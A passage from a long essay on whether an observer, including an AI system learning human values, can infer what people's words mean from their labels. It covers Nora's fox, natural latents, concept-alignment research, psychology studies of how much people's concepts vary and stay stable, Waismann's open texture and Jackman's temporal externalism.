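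Much of the original argument carries over. The last row is a reversed explanation, and the proof is the same with "everything outside the extension" in place of the minus sign. The argument about simplicity also applies to the process that ignores the extension. We can compute *L* from any hypothesis that fits, and adding just a few instructions to a program for *L* gives the hypothesis that "dog" applies to nothing and Nora answers out of habit.

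However, the idea that a person wants exactly what she does has no exact counterpart for concepts. A reward function can score the same action differently in different states, whereas an extension is normally a set of things. Nora calls the same fox "dog" at dusk and "not a dog" at noon, and no set of animals makes both answers right. If the meaning of "dog" does not change with the light, she has made at least one mistake about that fox, but her answers do not show which. She can be infallible only under a hypothesis that lets the extension vary, like the one in the third row.

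The theorem about regret needs a new measure of the observer's mistakes, such as the number of objects the observer misclassifies. The proof is then short. Whatever extension the observer chooses, the set of all the other objects also fits Nora's answers with some error process. If that set were correct, the observer would be wrong about every object.

The conjecture about complexity would need new evidence, because people's ideas about rationality are complicated and variable, while their ideas about seeing badly in poor light may be fairly simple. The shortest program for Nora's answers may contain a description of dogs and a rule about dusk, but even then her concept would be no simpler than the degenerate alternatives.

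Concepts have one advantage over preferences because the same errors can affect many words. In poor light, Nora may also take a bush for a crouching man and a plastic bag for a cat. A single rule about shapes at dusk explains all these mistakes, whereas an observer who denied that she made mistakes would need a separate odd extension for each word. Suppose that one error process handles all her words and distinguishes between them only by their extensions. A process that ignored the extension would then give the same answers for "dog", "cat" and "man". Nora's answers differ, so the assumption rules out that process. It does not rule out the reversed explanation, because we could reverse the extensions of all her words at once.

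### Second looks, second opinions and daylight

One remedy is to let Nora walk closer. She does, and says, "Oh, it's a fox." But if she uses "dog" to cover foxes, she was right the first time and the closer look misled her. To prefer the later answer, we have to assume that a closer look usually improves her judgement. That is reasonable here, because she can now see differences that were invisible before. But second judgements are not always better. A student can talk herself out of a correct answer in an exam, and people may answer differently about a borderline case without having learned anything new.

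Nora's expectations are better evidence. If she whistles to the animal at dusk and is astonished when it disappears into a burrow, she presumably thought it was the sort of animal she calls a dog in daylight. An observer still has to assume that she was surprised because she had misidentified the animal, not because she thought it was a badly trained dog. That assumption is more reasonable if her other actions fit it, such as looking for the animal's owner.

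Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed a related approach for AI systems in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). People who evaluate a system may misunderstand what it has done, so their ratings can be a poor guide to what they value. Lang and Forré suggested modelling the evaluators' beliefs and using that model to interpret their ratings. They also analysed when the ratings leave the evaluators' values ambiguous even with such a model. Similarly, an observer who knew that Nora believed the animal had a collar and floppy ears could treat "dog" as a sensible label for what she thought she saw. The observer could then separate her concept from her error, but only with some independent way to find out what she believed.

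Another possible remedy is to look for agreement between people. Suppose that each of eleven people has a 70% chance of labelling an animal correctly, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, but only about 8% of the time if each person's chance is 30%. An observer cannot tell these cases apart from the labels alone, because swapping which answers count as right turns 70% into 30% without changing any label. The observer therefore has to assume that people are right more often than not. The calculation also assumes that their mistakes are independent, but at dusk the poor light might lead all eleven to mistake the same fox for a dog.

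Finally, the observer could count only the labels that people give in good conditions. Daylight is better than dusk for telling a fox from a dog, but darkness is better for telling whether a mushroom glows. The good conditions therefore depend on what the word means, which is what the observer was trying to find out. (Warren's theory of "plus" had a similar problem with normal situations.) The observer could instead define good conditions as those in which a person can tell the most things apart. That rule favours daylight for the fox without relying on what "fox" means, but it wrongly favours daylight for words like "glowing" too.

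People rely on all of these remedies, usually with success. But each adds an assumption about which judgements to trust, and the labels alone do not justify that assumption.

### When concepts and preferences are both unknown

An observer often knows neither what a person wants nor how she categorises things. Suppose Nora crosses the road to avoid a fox. She may dislike dogs and not distinguish foxes from them. An observer who assumes that she does distinguish them may conclude that she dislikes foxes in particular.

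Sunayana Rane and colleagues studied this kind of error in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). They argued that an AI system has to represent a situation the way people do before it can match their values, and showed formally that ignoring people's concepts can lead to systematic errors about what they want. They proposed inferring concepts and values together. In their experiments, people who watched someone act took that person's concepts into account, much as the proposed method does.

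Inferring people's concepts and errors together is more realistic than treating either as known, but it also gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. Nora might cross the road to avoid a fox because she dislikes dogs and counts foxes as dogs, because she dislikes foxes and doesn't count them as dogs, or because she dislikes dogs, doesn't count foxes as dogs, and has bad eyesight that made her mistake the fox for one. Joint inference can favour one of these explanations only if some concepts, values or errors are more likely than others to begin with.

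### Is a log a tree?

Some AI alignment researchers think that much of the information missing from the labels comes from the world. On their view, a word such as "tree" refers to a real pattern. Children learn the word from very few examples, which they could not do unless they already tended to group trees together. A society that had never had contact with ours would probably have a concept of trees too, if it lived among them. And if we can learn facts about other trees by studying a few, trees must have something in common.

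Researchers who hold this view allow for borderline cases between trees and other plants. A pattern can be exact and still have such cases. Suppose the heights of shrubs in some region average 3 metres and those of trees 9 metres, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If shrubs and trees are equally common, a plant 6.5 metres tall has a 79% chance of being a tree. That plant is a doubtful case, but the two averages and the 79% are exact. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* applies a similar idea to definitions. Almost any simple rule for a natural group has exceptions, but "feathered flying things" can still direct a listener to birds.

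Critics ask whether acorns, seedlings, fallen trunks and logs without their bark count as trees. Different cultures may disagree, and one person may give different answers on different occasions. Suppose Nora would call a log a tree after a walk in the woods but not after a visit to a timber yard. We could credit her with a single concept that logs partly satisfy, two related concepts, or a habit of choosing words that no stable concept explains. The critics argue that no unique method matches a person's labels to patterns in the world. Any such method requires choosing a programming language and a level of abstraction, and if there are few labels, different choices can give different results.

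The pattern in the example with heights also depends on someone's choices to measure height rather than, say, the number of stems, and to divide the plants into two groups. The chance that the 6.5-metre plant is a tree depends on the mix of plants as well. On a heath with nine shrubs for every tree, it falls from 79% to 30%. A defender can say that this change in the mix leaves the pattern the same, because the average heights of the two groups don't change.

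Defenders reply that such choices matter less as evidence accumulates, because everybody learns from the same world. They add that a person who kept logs and saplings under separate concepts would miss facts about saplings that she could have learned from logs. This is a good point about wood, since we can learn how living trees grow from the rings in a log. It is less convincing about water or shade, since a log doesn't need water and provides little shade. Whether grouping logs with trees is useful depends on what we want to predict.

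Even living trees fit more than one real pattern. *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2021) explains that trees evolved separately in different lineages. Grouping plants by form is useful for knowing what will shade a garden, but grouping them by ancestry, to know which are closely related, puts trees in different groups. People often classify animals by ancestry, as the experiment with the raccoon-like skunk showed, but they evidently don't classify trees that way. Since both patterns are real, we can't tell which one a speaker has in mind by asking which is real.

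### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to specify when two minds must share a pattern. He argues that people's values concern latent variables, which are things in their picture of the world that they don't observe directly, such as whether a tree is healthy. An AI system may picture the world differently, so it needs some way to find the corresponding variable in its own picture.

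In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell gave conditions that guarantee a match. Suppose that Nora and an AI system make the same predictions about two handfuls of leaves from one tree, although each uses different latent variables to make them. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Once its value is known, one handful gives no further information about the other.
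- Either handful by itself reveals its value.

The species of the tree roughly meets both conditions. We can tell from either handful that the tree is an oak, and once we know that, we can learn little more about the first handful from the second.

Suppose Nora's variable meets the first condition and the AI system's variable meets the second. Anyone can read the value of the system's variable from either handful, so both handfuls always give the same value. But once we know the value of Nora's variable, the handfuls are independent, so they can always give the same value only if that value can no longer vary. Nora's variable therefore determines the system's. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, and Nora and the system can translate between them perfectly. Real leaves also share the season and the tree's health, so the conditions hold only approximately, but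 Wentworth and Lorell proved that small departures from them weaken the result only slightly.

This is a much better argument than a bare appeal to similarity, because it shows exactly what two observers need to have in common. It also gives a reason to reject some strange extensions of Nora's word "dog". "Dogs in daylight, dogs and foxes at dusk" is unlikely to correspond to a natural latent, just as Lewis would have said it is not a natural property. But biologists place foxes in the dog family, so dogs and foxes together may form a natural group, and the argument does not rule out this wider concept.

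The theorem also starts from a particular division of the evidence, which affects what an observer can learn. The observer can learn a tree's species from two handfuls of its leaves, or the type of woodland from two of the trees in it. The observer still has to decide which of these variables a person's word refers to, and a log may not clearly fall under any of them.

Even complete knowledge of the brain might not settle such questions. *Goodhart: Endgame*, an essay in Charlie Steiner's series *Reducing Goodhart*, argues that several accounts of what a person wants can fit the exact state of his brain, and that all of them can be acceptable, so we need not treat them as competing guesses at a single truth. If that is right, a person's preferences are partly indeterminate, and an AI system that looked for his one true set of values would be looking for something that does not exist.

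I find this more plausible for logs than for the fox. If Nora whistles to the animal, looks round for its owner and is embarrassed when she sees it up close, any credible psychological account of her will treat "dog" as a mistake. For a log stripped of its bark, a psychologist could describe her as having either one concept with vague boundaries or two concepts, and there may be nothing in her brain or behaviour that favours either description.

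## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

Nora is one speaker, but most of the studies described so far pool answers from many speakers. The THINGS choices come from more than 12,000 people. Pooling makes sense if everyone who uses a word has much the same concept and each person's concept stays the same from one day to the next. Psychologists have tested both assumptions and found that people's answers differ a good deal, even about finches and furniture, but it is harder to tell whether their concepts differ too.

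### Counting the versions of "finch"

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a concept in a population. They recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each a target, either one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. A participant given "finch" answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for every pair of the other nine animals. Each question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

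The researchers then sorted the people who shared a target into groups. Their method favours a small number of groups but also requires the members of a group to give similar answers. The preference for few groups comes from the Chinese restaurant process, which treats people as customers and groups as tables. Customers enter one at a time, and each either joins a table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. If nine people have sat down, the tenth has a one in ten chance of starting a new table. For 100 people, this rule alone produces about five groups on average, before the method takes their answers into account.

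The method then adjusts the grouping to fit people's answers. Marti and colleagues assumed that two people in the same group would agree 88% of the time, as often as one person repeats her own answers. That is about 32 of the 36 questions, so two people who agree on only 20 probably belong to different groups. With 100 people per target, the method found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The researchers found similar numbers of groups when they removed the method's preference for few groups.

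To estimate how many groups their sample had missed, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in a forest from the animals they have caught. A simple version is

*S* + ((*n* − 1) / *n*) × *f*<sub>1</sub>² / (2*f*<sub>2</sub>),

where *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of groups with one member and *f*<sub>2</sub> is the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members. The estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about 14. A refined version gave estimates from about 5 to 50, depending on the word, and Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

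In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions like "Is a finch smart?" The experiment used 105 such questions about each animal or politician. The answers produced 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Participants in the first experiment did not realise how much they differed. They typically guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with their answer, whether almost nobody did or nearly 80% did. Marti and colleagues see this as a strong bias towards believing that others share one's own meanings, but it may be closer to ignorance. Someone who has no idea how opinion divides, and who considers every division equally likely, should still treat her own answer as slight evidence about other people's. She should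 then expect exactly two thirds of them to agree with her. That guess will be much too high if she is in a small minority, but she has no way of knowing whether she is.

### Different concepts or different opinions

Like the odd-one-out task, these questions don't test which things people apply a word to. Two birdwatchers could agree about which birds are finches and disagree about whether finches are smart. The politicians are a clearer example, because "Donald Trump" names one man, and people can only disagree about whether he is interesting if they have the same man in mind.

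The questions about similarity are also ambiguous. A penguin is like a chicken in being a bird and like a whale in living at sea. If half the participants judge by ancestry and half by habitat, consistently throughout the session, the method will find two clear groups. Yet all the participants might know the same facts about penguins and call the same animals penguins.

Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things, and that participants may have disagreed about what "interesting" means rather than about Trump. They reply that different answers still indicate some underlying difference, and that on several theories a word's meaning depends on the features people associate with it. On those theories, people do have different concepts of Trump, but that conclusion is much less surprising, since nobody doubts that people associate different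 things with a politician.

The standard of 88% is also demanding, because it comes from questions repeated within one session, when people may remember their earlier answers. If a woman's answers next month matched today's on only 20 questions, the method would probably put her two sets of answers in different groups. Marti and colleagues' average of 50% agreement between people is hard to compare with the 88%, because it can't be a simple count of matching answers. When people split evenly between two possible answers, about half of all pairs agree, and any other split produces more agreement, but the average for one target was only 33%.

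If people have different concepts, someone who is unusual in one kind of judgement should be unusual in a corresponding way in another. For example, if one person thinks darts is a better example of a sport than hiking and another thinks the opposite, the first should also say that skill matters more to being a sport, and the second that exercise does. Hampton and Passanisi (2015), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, looked for matches of this kind. For each of six categories, including sports, fish and tools, students in Sicily rated how typical 12 examples were and how important 12 features were. They repeated the ratings two weeks later. Hampton and Passanisi excluded students who seemed inattentive or might have copied from each other, which left 20.

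For the examples, the average correlation was 0.62 between a person's two sets of ratings and 0.37 between the ratings of two different people. For the features, the figures were 0.60 and 0.32. The students therefore had lasting views of their own. Pairs who rated the examples alike in the first session also tended to do so in the second, and the same was true of the features. But pairs who rated the examples of a category alike were hardly more likely than other pairs to rate its features alike. The correlation between the two kinds of agreement was 0.07, no higher than the 0.09 for unrelated categories, such as examples of fish and features of sports. Four more samples led to the same conclusion.

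This result fits poorly with the idea that each person uses a single concept of a sport for both kinds of judgement. Hampton and Passanisi suggest that people draw on different mental resources for the two tasks. Marti and colleagues could not test this, because different people took part in their two experiments. The people in each of their groups may therefore answer one kind of question alike without sharing a concept in any wider sense.

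A 2013 study by Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms, described by Hampton and Passanisi, gives more direct evidence that extensions differ, meaning that people disagree about which things a word applies to and not just about what those things are like. The study looked at which items people include in eight categories. For five of the categories, it was better to treat the participants as two or more groups than as one. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and the other group did the reverse.

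### Happy faces and left-facing fish

People may also disagree because the object itself is ambiguous. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this ambiguity from differences between people's concepts. They used cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the curve of the mouth and the width of the eyes. In the first experiment, 253 people worked in relays. Each person used a slider to adjust one feature of a face, then passed the face to the next person, who adjusted another. In some relays people tried to make the face as happy as possible, in others as sad as possible, and in others to make it as uncertain as possible whether the face was happy.

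In the second experiment, 684 other people rated 1,028 of these faces on six emotions. Liu and colleagues combined the ratings into a positive and a negative score and measured how far apart two people's scores were for the same face. People disagreed most about the ambiguous faces, with an average distance of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the happy faces and 0.71 for the sad ones.

Ratings of the single word "happy", by contrast, varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. People also agreed more closely about how sad a happy face was (the standard deviation averaged 0.46) than about how happy it was (0.59). Liu and colleagues infer that people's concepts of happiness differ even for clear cases, and suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not.

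People's ratings might simply spread out more at the top of a scale, so the researchers adjusted for each person's use of the slider. They also found that the happier a happy face looked on average, the less its ratings varied, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But participants rated how happy a face looked, not whether it was happy, so two people could agree that a face was happy and still put the slider in different places. Participants also rated each face only once, so some of the variation may come from people who would have answered differently a few minutes later.

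Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts, drawn in 236 countries and territories. The sketches came from an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw something, such as a fish, while a neural network tries to recognise it. Pera and colleagues used an image model to place similar sketches close together, then looked for dense clusters. The median concept had two clusters, while doughnuts had one and watermelons had nine.

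Some of these clusters have little to do with what people mean. Fish had two clusters because some people drew them facing left and others facing right. Pizza had a cluster of slices and a cluster of whole pizzas, and the cluster most similar to the slices was one of triangles. Somebody who draws a slice presumably knows that a whole pizza is a pizza too. Players have only 20 seconds, so they draw whatever is quick and easy to recognise, and the data include only the sketches that the network recognised.

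Pera and colleagues' comparison of countries is more informative. They grouped countries by how their players drew things and compared the result with the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. The sketches matched the survey 32% more closely than translated words did. Part of this advantage may come from the way they measured words, because countries with the same main language automatically had the same score, so the United States and Australia, for instance, were equally similar to Italy. Still, the sketches are good evidence that people in different countries picture the same thing differently, though not that they would disagree about which things are pizzas.

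### A cup that nobody means

When people differ, averaging their answers can produce a concept that none of them has. Suppose Ana calls a container a cup if it has a handle, Ben if it is small and Cleo if it is china. All three follow their rules without exception.

| Container | Ana (handle) | Ben (small) | Cleo (china) | Share who say "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China teacup | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
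| Small steel mug | yes | yes | no | 67% |
| Large china soup bowl with a handle | yes | no | yes | 67% |
| Small china tea bowl | no | yes | yes | 67% |
| Large metal tankard | yes | no | no | 33% |
| Paper cup | no | yes | no | 33% |
| Large china salad bowl | no | no | yes | 33% |
| Large glass jar | no | no | no | 0% |

Nobody in the example has a concept with a blurred edge, but a researcher who saw only the last column would probably infer that they all share one. A prototype that is small, made of china and has a handle would fit the numbers perfectly, since each of these features raises the share by a third, even though nobody has stored that prototype.

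Taking the majority answer for each container doesn't capture how Ana, Ben or Cleo uses the word. The majority includes the top four containers and excludes the rest, and each person disagrees with it about two. Yet the majority predicts each person's answers better than another person does. Ana, for example, agrees with the majority about six of the eight containers but with Ben about only four. A group average can therefore predict individuals' answers well without matching any one person's. Marti and colleagues credit a similar warning to Ledyard Tucker and Samuel Messick, who observed in 1963 that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant.

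Something like this happens with sports. If Verheyen and Storms's two groups are equally large, about 60% of people will count darts as a sport and about 60% will count hiking as one. The average across everyone would show no preference between the two, although each group has a clear preference.

The table could also describe one woman on three days, if she went by handles on Monday, size on Tuesday and material on Wednesday. To find out whether people vary like this, researchers have to ask them the same questions more than once.

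### Asking the same person twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first item belonged to the category named by the second. The students answered again in a second session, which took place a month later according to Hampton and Passanisi. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

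The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers about items that were very typical of a category, as a chair is of furniture, or unrelated to it, as a cucumber is. They disagreed with each other about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their minds. As many as 30% may change their answer to a doubtful question like whether a pencil is a tool. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

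Other studies have found many such doubtful items. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes research by Hampton in which people only just included sinks among kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. There was no obvious break between members and non-members.

Lawrence Barsalou asked people to rate how typical things are of a category instead of whether they belong to it. The blog post *Barsalou* (2012) summarises the results he published in 1987. When people rated the same items again after an hour, their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.92. The correlation fell to 0.87 after a day and about 0.80 after a week or more. The correlation between two people's ratings was much lower, averaging between 0.30 and 0.60 in different groups of participants.

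Eleanor Rosch, whose work in the 1970s did much to establish prototype theory, reported correlations above 0.90 between people, but she was comparing group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, the averages of two groups of 100 such people correlate at about 0.98.

Barsalou's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a concept people share. A correlation of 0.80 between a person's two sets of ratings means that about 80% of the variation in them is stable and 20% is new each time, if the changes on the two occasions are unrelated. If different people's ratings have a correlation of 0.45, the middle of his range, then about 45% of the variation is common to everyone, 35% is stable but specific to the individual, and 20% changes from one occasion to the next. Hampton and Passanisi deliberately chose examples of middling typicality,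 which leave more room for disagreement, and the ratings they collected give 37%, 25% and 38% for the same three shares.

Barsalou concluded that stable concepts are an "analytic fiction". He thought people build a concept when they need it, from whatever knowledge the situation brings to mind. But if four fifths of the variation in a person's ratings lasts for a week or more, something about their concepts must be fairly stable.

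Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, raised several objections. Most of the changes in a person's ratings concerned moderately typical items, which have the most room to move on the scale, and people were more consistent when they ranked items than when they rated them. Barsalou had also cited experiments in which context changed the ratings. In one, coffee and tea were rated as more typical beverages after people read about two secretaries having a drink on their morning break. Scott replied that these people were probably rating something else, such as drinks that secretaries have in the morning, while their concept of a beverage stayed the same.

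Participants usually see all the items of a category on one page, so they might work out a concept from the list. To test this, Scott showed 31 students one item at a time, with ten categories in random order. Their average ratings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with those of students who used the printed lists, and of 0.81 to 0.97 with the ratings Rosch had collected almost thirty years earlier. This is good evidence that the list makes little difference to average ratings, but much weaker evidence that any individual's concept is stable, because averages are stable even when individuals are not. Scott makes the same point about Rosch's figures.

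### Better and worse odd numbers

Barsalou's argument also assumes that typicality ratings reflect the concept. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman gave a reason to doubt this. They asked people to rate how good various numbers are as examples of an odd number, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The number 3 averaged 1.6, and 447 averaged 3.7. Yet 447 is exactly as odd as 3, and people agree that a number is either odd or not.

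The ratings must therefore reflect something other than degrees of oddness. Perhaps 3 comes to mind more easily, or people can tell more quickly that it is odd. If so, a person's ratings of odd numbers could also change from week to week without any change in the concept, for example after they move into a house numbered 447. This would be easy to explain if, as Laurence and Margolis (1999) propose in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, a concept is a simple mental symbol linked to several kinds of information. "Odd number" could be linked both to a test (divide by two and check for a remainder) and to familiar examples. People would use the test to decide whether a number is odd, and the examples to rate it.

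People's typicality ratings can also differ from their membership judgments for ordinary words. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), Hampton reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that people were generally more likely to include more typical items in a category, but there were exceptions. Hampton and Passanisi give the example of bats, which people rated as moderately typical of birds but hardly ever counted as birds.

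The experiment with odd numbers shows only that graded ratings are compatible with a sharp boundary, not that "furniture" has one. McCloskey and Glucksberg's evidence is different, because their students answered yes or no and still changed their minds.

Even so, a changed answer doesn't prove that the concept changed. Someone might say on Monday that 91 is a prime number and on Tuesday that it isn't, because she has noticed that it is 7 × 13. Her concept of a prime number stayed the same, and she corrected a mistake. It is harder to explain a student's change of mind about whether bookends are furniture in this way, because she has probably not learned anything new about bookends.

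### Why an answer might change

A person's concept may be stable even though they consult only part of it at a time. Koriat and Sorka (2017) defend a model in which people decide whether something belongs to a category by sampling considerations for and against. Suppose a student knows ten things that bear on whether bookends are furniture, six in favour and four against, and each time she is asked, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. She will say yes two thirds of the time. If someone asks her twice, her two answers will differ 44% of the time, although her knowledge hasn't changed.

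If Barsalou is right, the concept itself is different each time someone uses it. Bookends may seem like furniture to a student who has been thinking about fitting out a study, and like office supplies to one who has been thinking about stationery. Koriat and Sorka also found that context affected people's decisions, but they explain this by saying that context changes which considerations people sample. The two accounts therefore differ mainly over whether "concept" means everything a person knows about furniture or the part she is using at the moment. That looks more like a choice of terminology than a disagreement about the mind.

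Or she may have no settled answer. Her concept of furniture may favour neither yes nor no, and she may choose one because the experimenter requires it. Her two answers would then not be attempts to report the same thing, and neither would be a mistake.

Different explanations can account for the same number of people changing their answers. Suppose 30% of people change their answer when asked a second time whether a pencil is a tool. Everyone might have a preference, half for yes and half for no, and give the preferred answer 82% of the time. Or 40% of people might be completely settled, again half on each side, while the other 60% are equally likely to say yes or no each time. Asking a third time would not separate these explanations, because in both cases 55% of people would give the same answer all three times. Asking a fourth time would help, because 13.5% of people would say yes twice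 and no twice under the first explanation, compared with 22.5% under the second. Researchers would need all four answers from about 120 people to pick the right explanation 95% of the time, but by the fourth time many participants might remember their earlier answers.

Asking people how sure they are of a decision is quicker than having them make it again. Koriat and Sorka found that people's confidence in a decision reflects how likely they think they are to repeat it. But someone who has a preference and recalls only some of her reasons for it may be as unsure as someone who has no preference.

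Giving her time to think might be more useful. With six considerations in favour and four against, a student who went through all ten would say yes every time. If there were five on each side, thinking longer would not settle the question. But she might break the tie by deciding on the spot that furniture has to stand on the floor. Her answers would then be consistent, and a researcher who met her afterwards could easily conclude that she had meant this all along.

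## Whether people can say what their words cover in new cases

An observer might ask the student beforehand to say what her concept of furniture covers, including things she has never come across, to avoid mistaking a new rule like hers for an old meaning. She can do this only if her concept already covers those things and she can tell what it covers.

### A cat that grows to a gigantic size

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal in the next room that looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. No definition of "cat" in use had provided for such an animal.

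Waismann thought that most words for things we find in the world have gaps of this kind, which he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann expected such gaps because we "cannot foresee completely all possible conditions" in which we will use a word (quoted in Zeifert, *Rethinking Hart*).

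Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Pink" and "heap" are vague because people hesitate over whether to apply them to colours and piles they see every day. More exact rules can remove this vagueness. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Rules can't remove open texture in the same way, because we don't know in advance which cases they will fail to cover.

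People may use a word for centuries without hesitation before a case arises that its meaning doesn't settle. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Speakers used to take for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medicine has since made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word is not adapted to the new situation.

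*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's work and objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. It is a question about knowledge whether the normal cat next door will be the size of a house tomorrow, and nobody can be certain that it won't. Open texture concerns the doubt that remains about whether to call the animal a cat after it has grown and everybody knows all the facts about it.

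### An aeroplane over the island

In 1982 the American philosopher Mark Wilson published an example that makes it hard to believe that a speaker's concept covers every case when her definition does not. In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) tells a version about people on an isolated island where the only flying things are birds. They call them "aves", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Then an islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane for the first time.

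If Edwin first sees the aeroplane in the sky, he calls it an ave without hesitation. When it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first finds it on the ground, he can see that it is not alive, so he doesn't call it an ave. When it takes off, he concludes that aves are not the only things that fly. In either case, he and his neighbours think he is using the word as he always has.

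Edwin could have the same brain and habits in both histories until the aeroplane arrives. His earlier use of "ave" would then favour neither "bird" nor "flying thing". Even if he already had two dispositions, to call an aeroplane an ave if he met it in the air and to refuse if he met it on the ground, they wouldn't settle whether it is one. The same aeroplane cannot both be an ave and not be one, so at least one of the dispositions would lead him to a wrong answer, and nothing shows which. A closer look helped with Nora's fox, but it doesn't help here because Edwin ends up with the same information about the aeroplane in both histories.

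In the other history, Edwin would have been just as convinced that he was following his old meaning, so his conviction is poor evidence of what he meant. Asking him in advance might not help either, because his answer could change depending on whether the question described "a metal thing flying overhead" or "a metal thing in a field that can take off".

Scientists can be in the same position. Jackman describes how naturalists named a type of zebra in Kenya "Grant's zebra" around 1820, and a few years later named another type, in what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. In his later book *Wandering Significance*, Wilson drew a general lesson from cases where words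 develop in unplanned ways. According to Milkov (2010), in *Mark Wilson, Wandering Significance*, the lesson is that analytic philosophers have been too optimistic about people's ability to form concepts with sharp boundaries.

### Can later use fix earlier meaning?

Jackman himself concludes instead that what a word means now depends partly on how people later use it, a view called temporal externalism. On this view, if Edwin first sees the aeroplane in the air, then "ave" meant "flying thing" all along. Many philosophers accept that the meaning of a person's words depends on earlier speakers and on the rest of the community. Jackman argues that it would be arbitrary to include the past of a shared practice but not its future.

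This does not require the future to cause anything in the past. Someone who said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election was right because of what happened in 1996, but the election did not change the remark.

Jackman makes the view more exact by considering all the histories that could pass through a given moment. A word's extension is settled at that moment if it is the same in all of them. If the future is open, the extension of "Grant's zebra" was not settled in 1820. The zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe do not, so "Grant's zebra has striped feet" is true in our history and false in a history where the name came to cover the whole species. According to Jackman, we can now say that the sentence was true in 1820, although nothing had settled its truth at the time.

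*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin could have understood "ave" the same way throughout only if he had a lasting belief about its meaning that left room for future events. It adds that nobody can explain how a belief could include such events. Jackman can reply that Edwin needs no such belief. On Jackman's view, later events help to fix what Edwin means even if he never thinks about them, just as chemistry might fix what "gold" means for people who know no chemistry.

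Another objection is that most people would deny that events in 1823 could affect what a naturalist meant in 1820. Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, answers that the objection confuses people's general beliefs about meaning with how they report what others say. For example, we say that seventeenth-century speakers talked about gold, although platinum passed all their standard tests for gold. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, points out that if large amounts of platinum had come into circulation before chemists could tell the two metals apart, both might now count as kinds of gold, as nephrite and jadeite both count as jade. The alternative, which he attributes to Wilson, is that the earlier speakers meant something indeterminate.

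That alternative is simpler, and it explains equally well why Edwin could have gone either way. Reporting old remarks in our own terms may be only a convenient habit. But the choice makes little difference to an observer who questions Edwin before the aeroplane arrives, because his word either has no definite extension yet or has one that depends on events neither of them can know about.

### Classifying without a definition

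The islanders had trouble with one new case, but people classify most new cases easily, even when they cannot define the word. According to Medin and Rips, early laboratory research treated learning a category as finding its definition. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday categories depend instead on properties that members generally have, though some may lack them. Someone can recognise a chair of an unfamiliar design without knowing what all chairs have in common.

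"Knowledge" is the best-known example in philosophy. Many philosophers had accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The head of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but most readers deny that he knows it.

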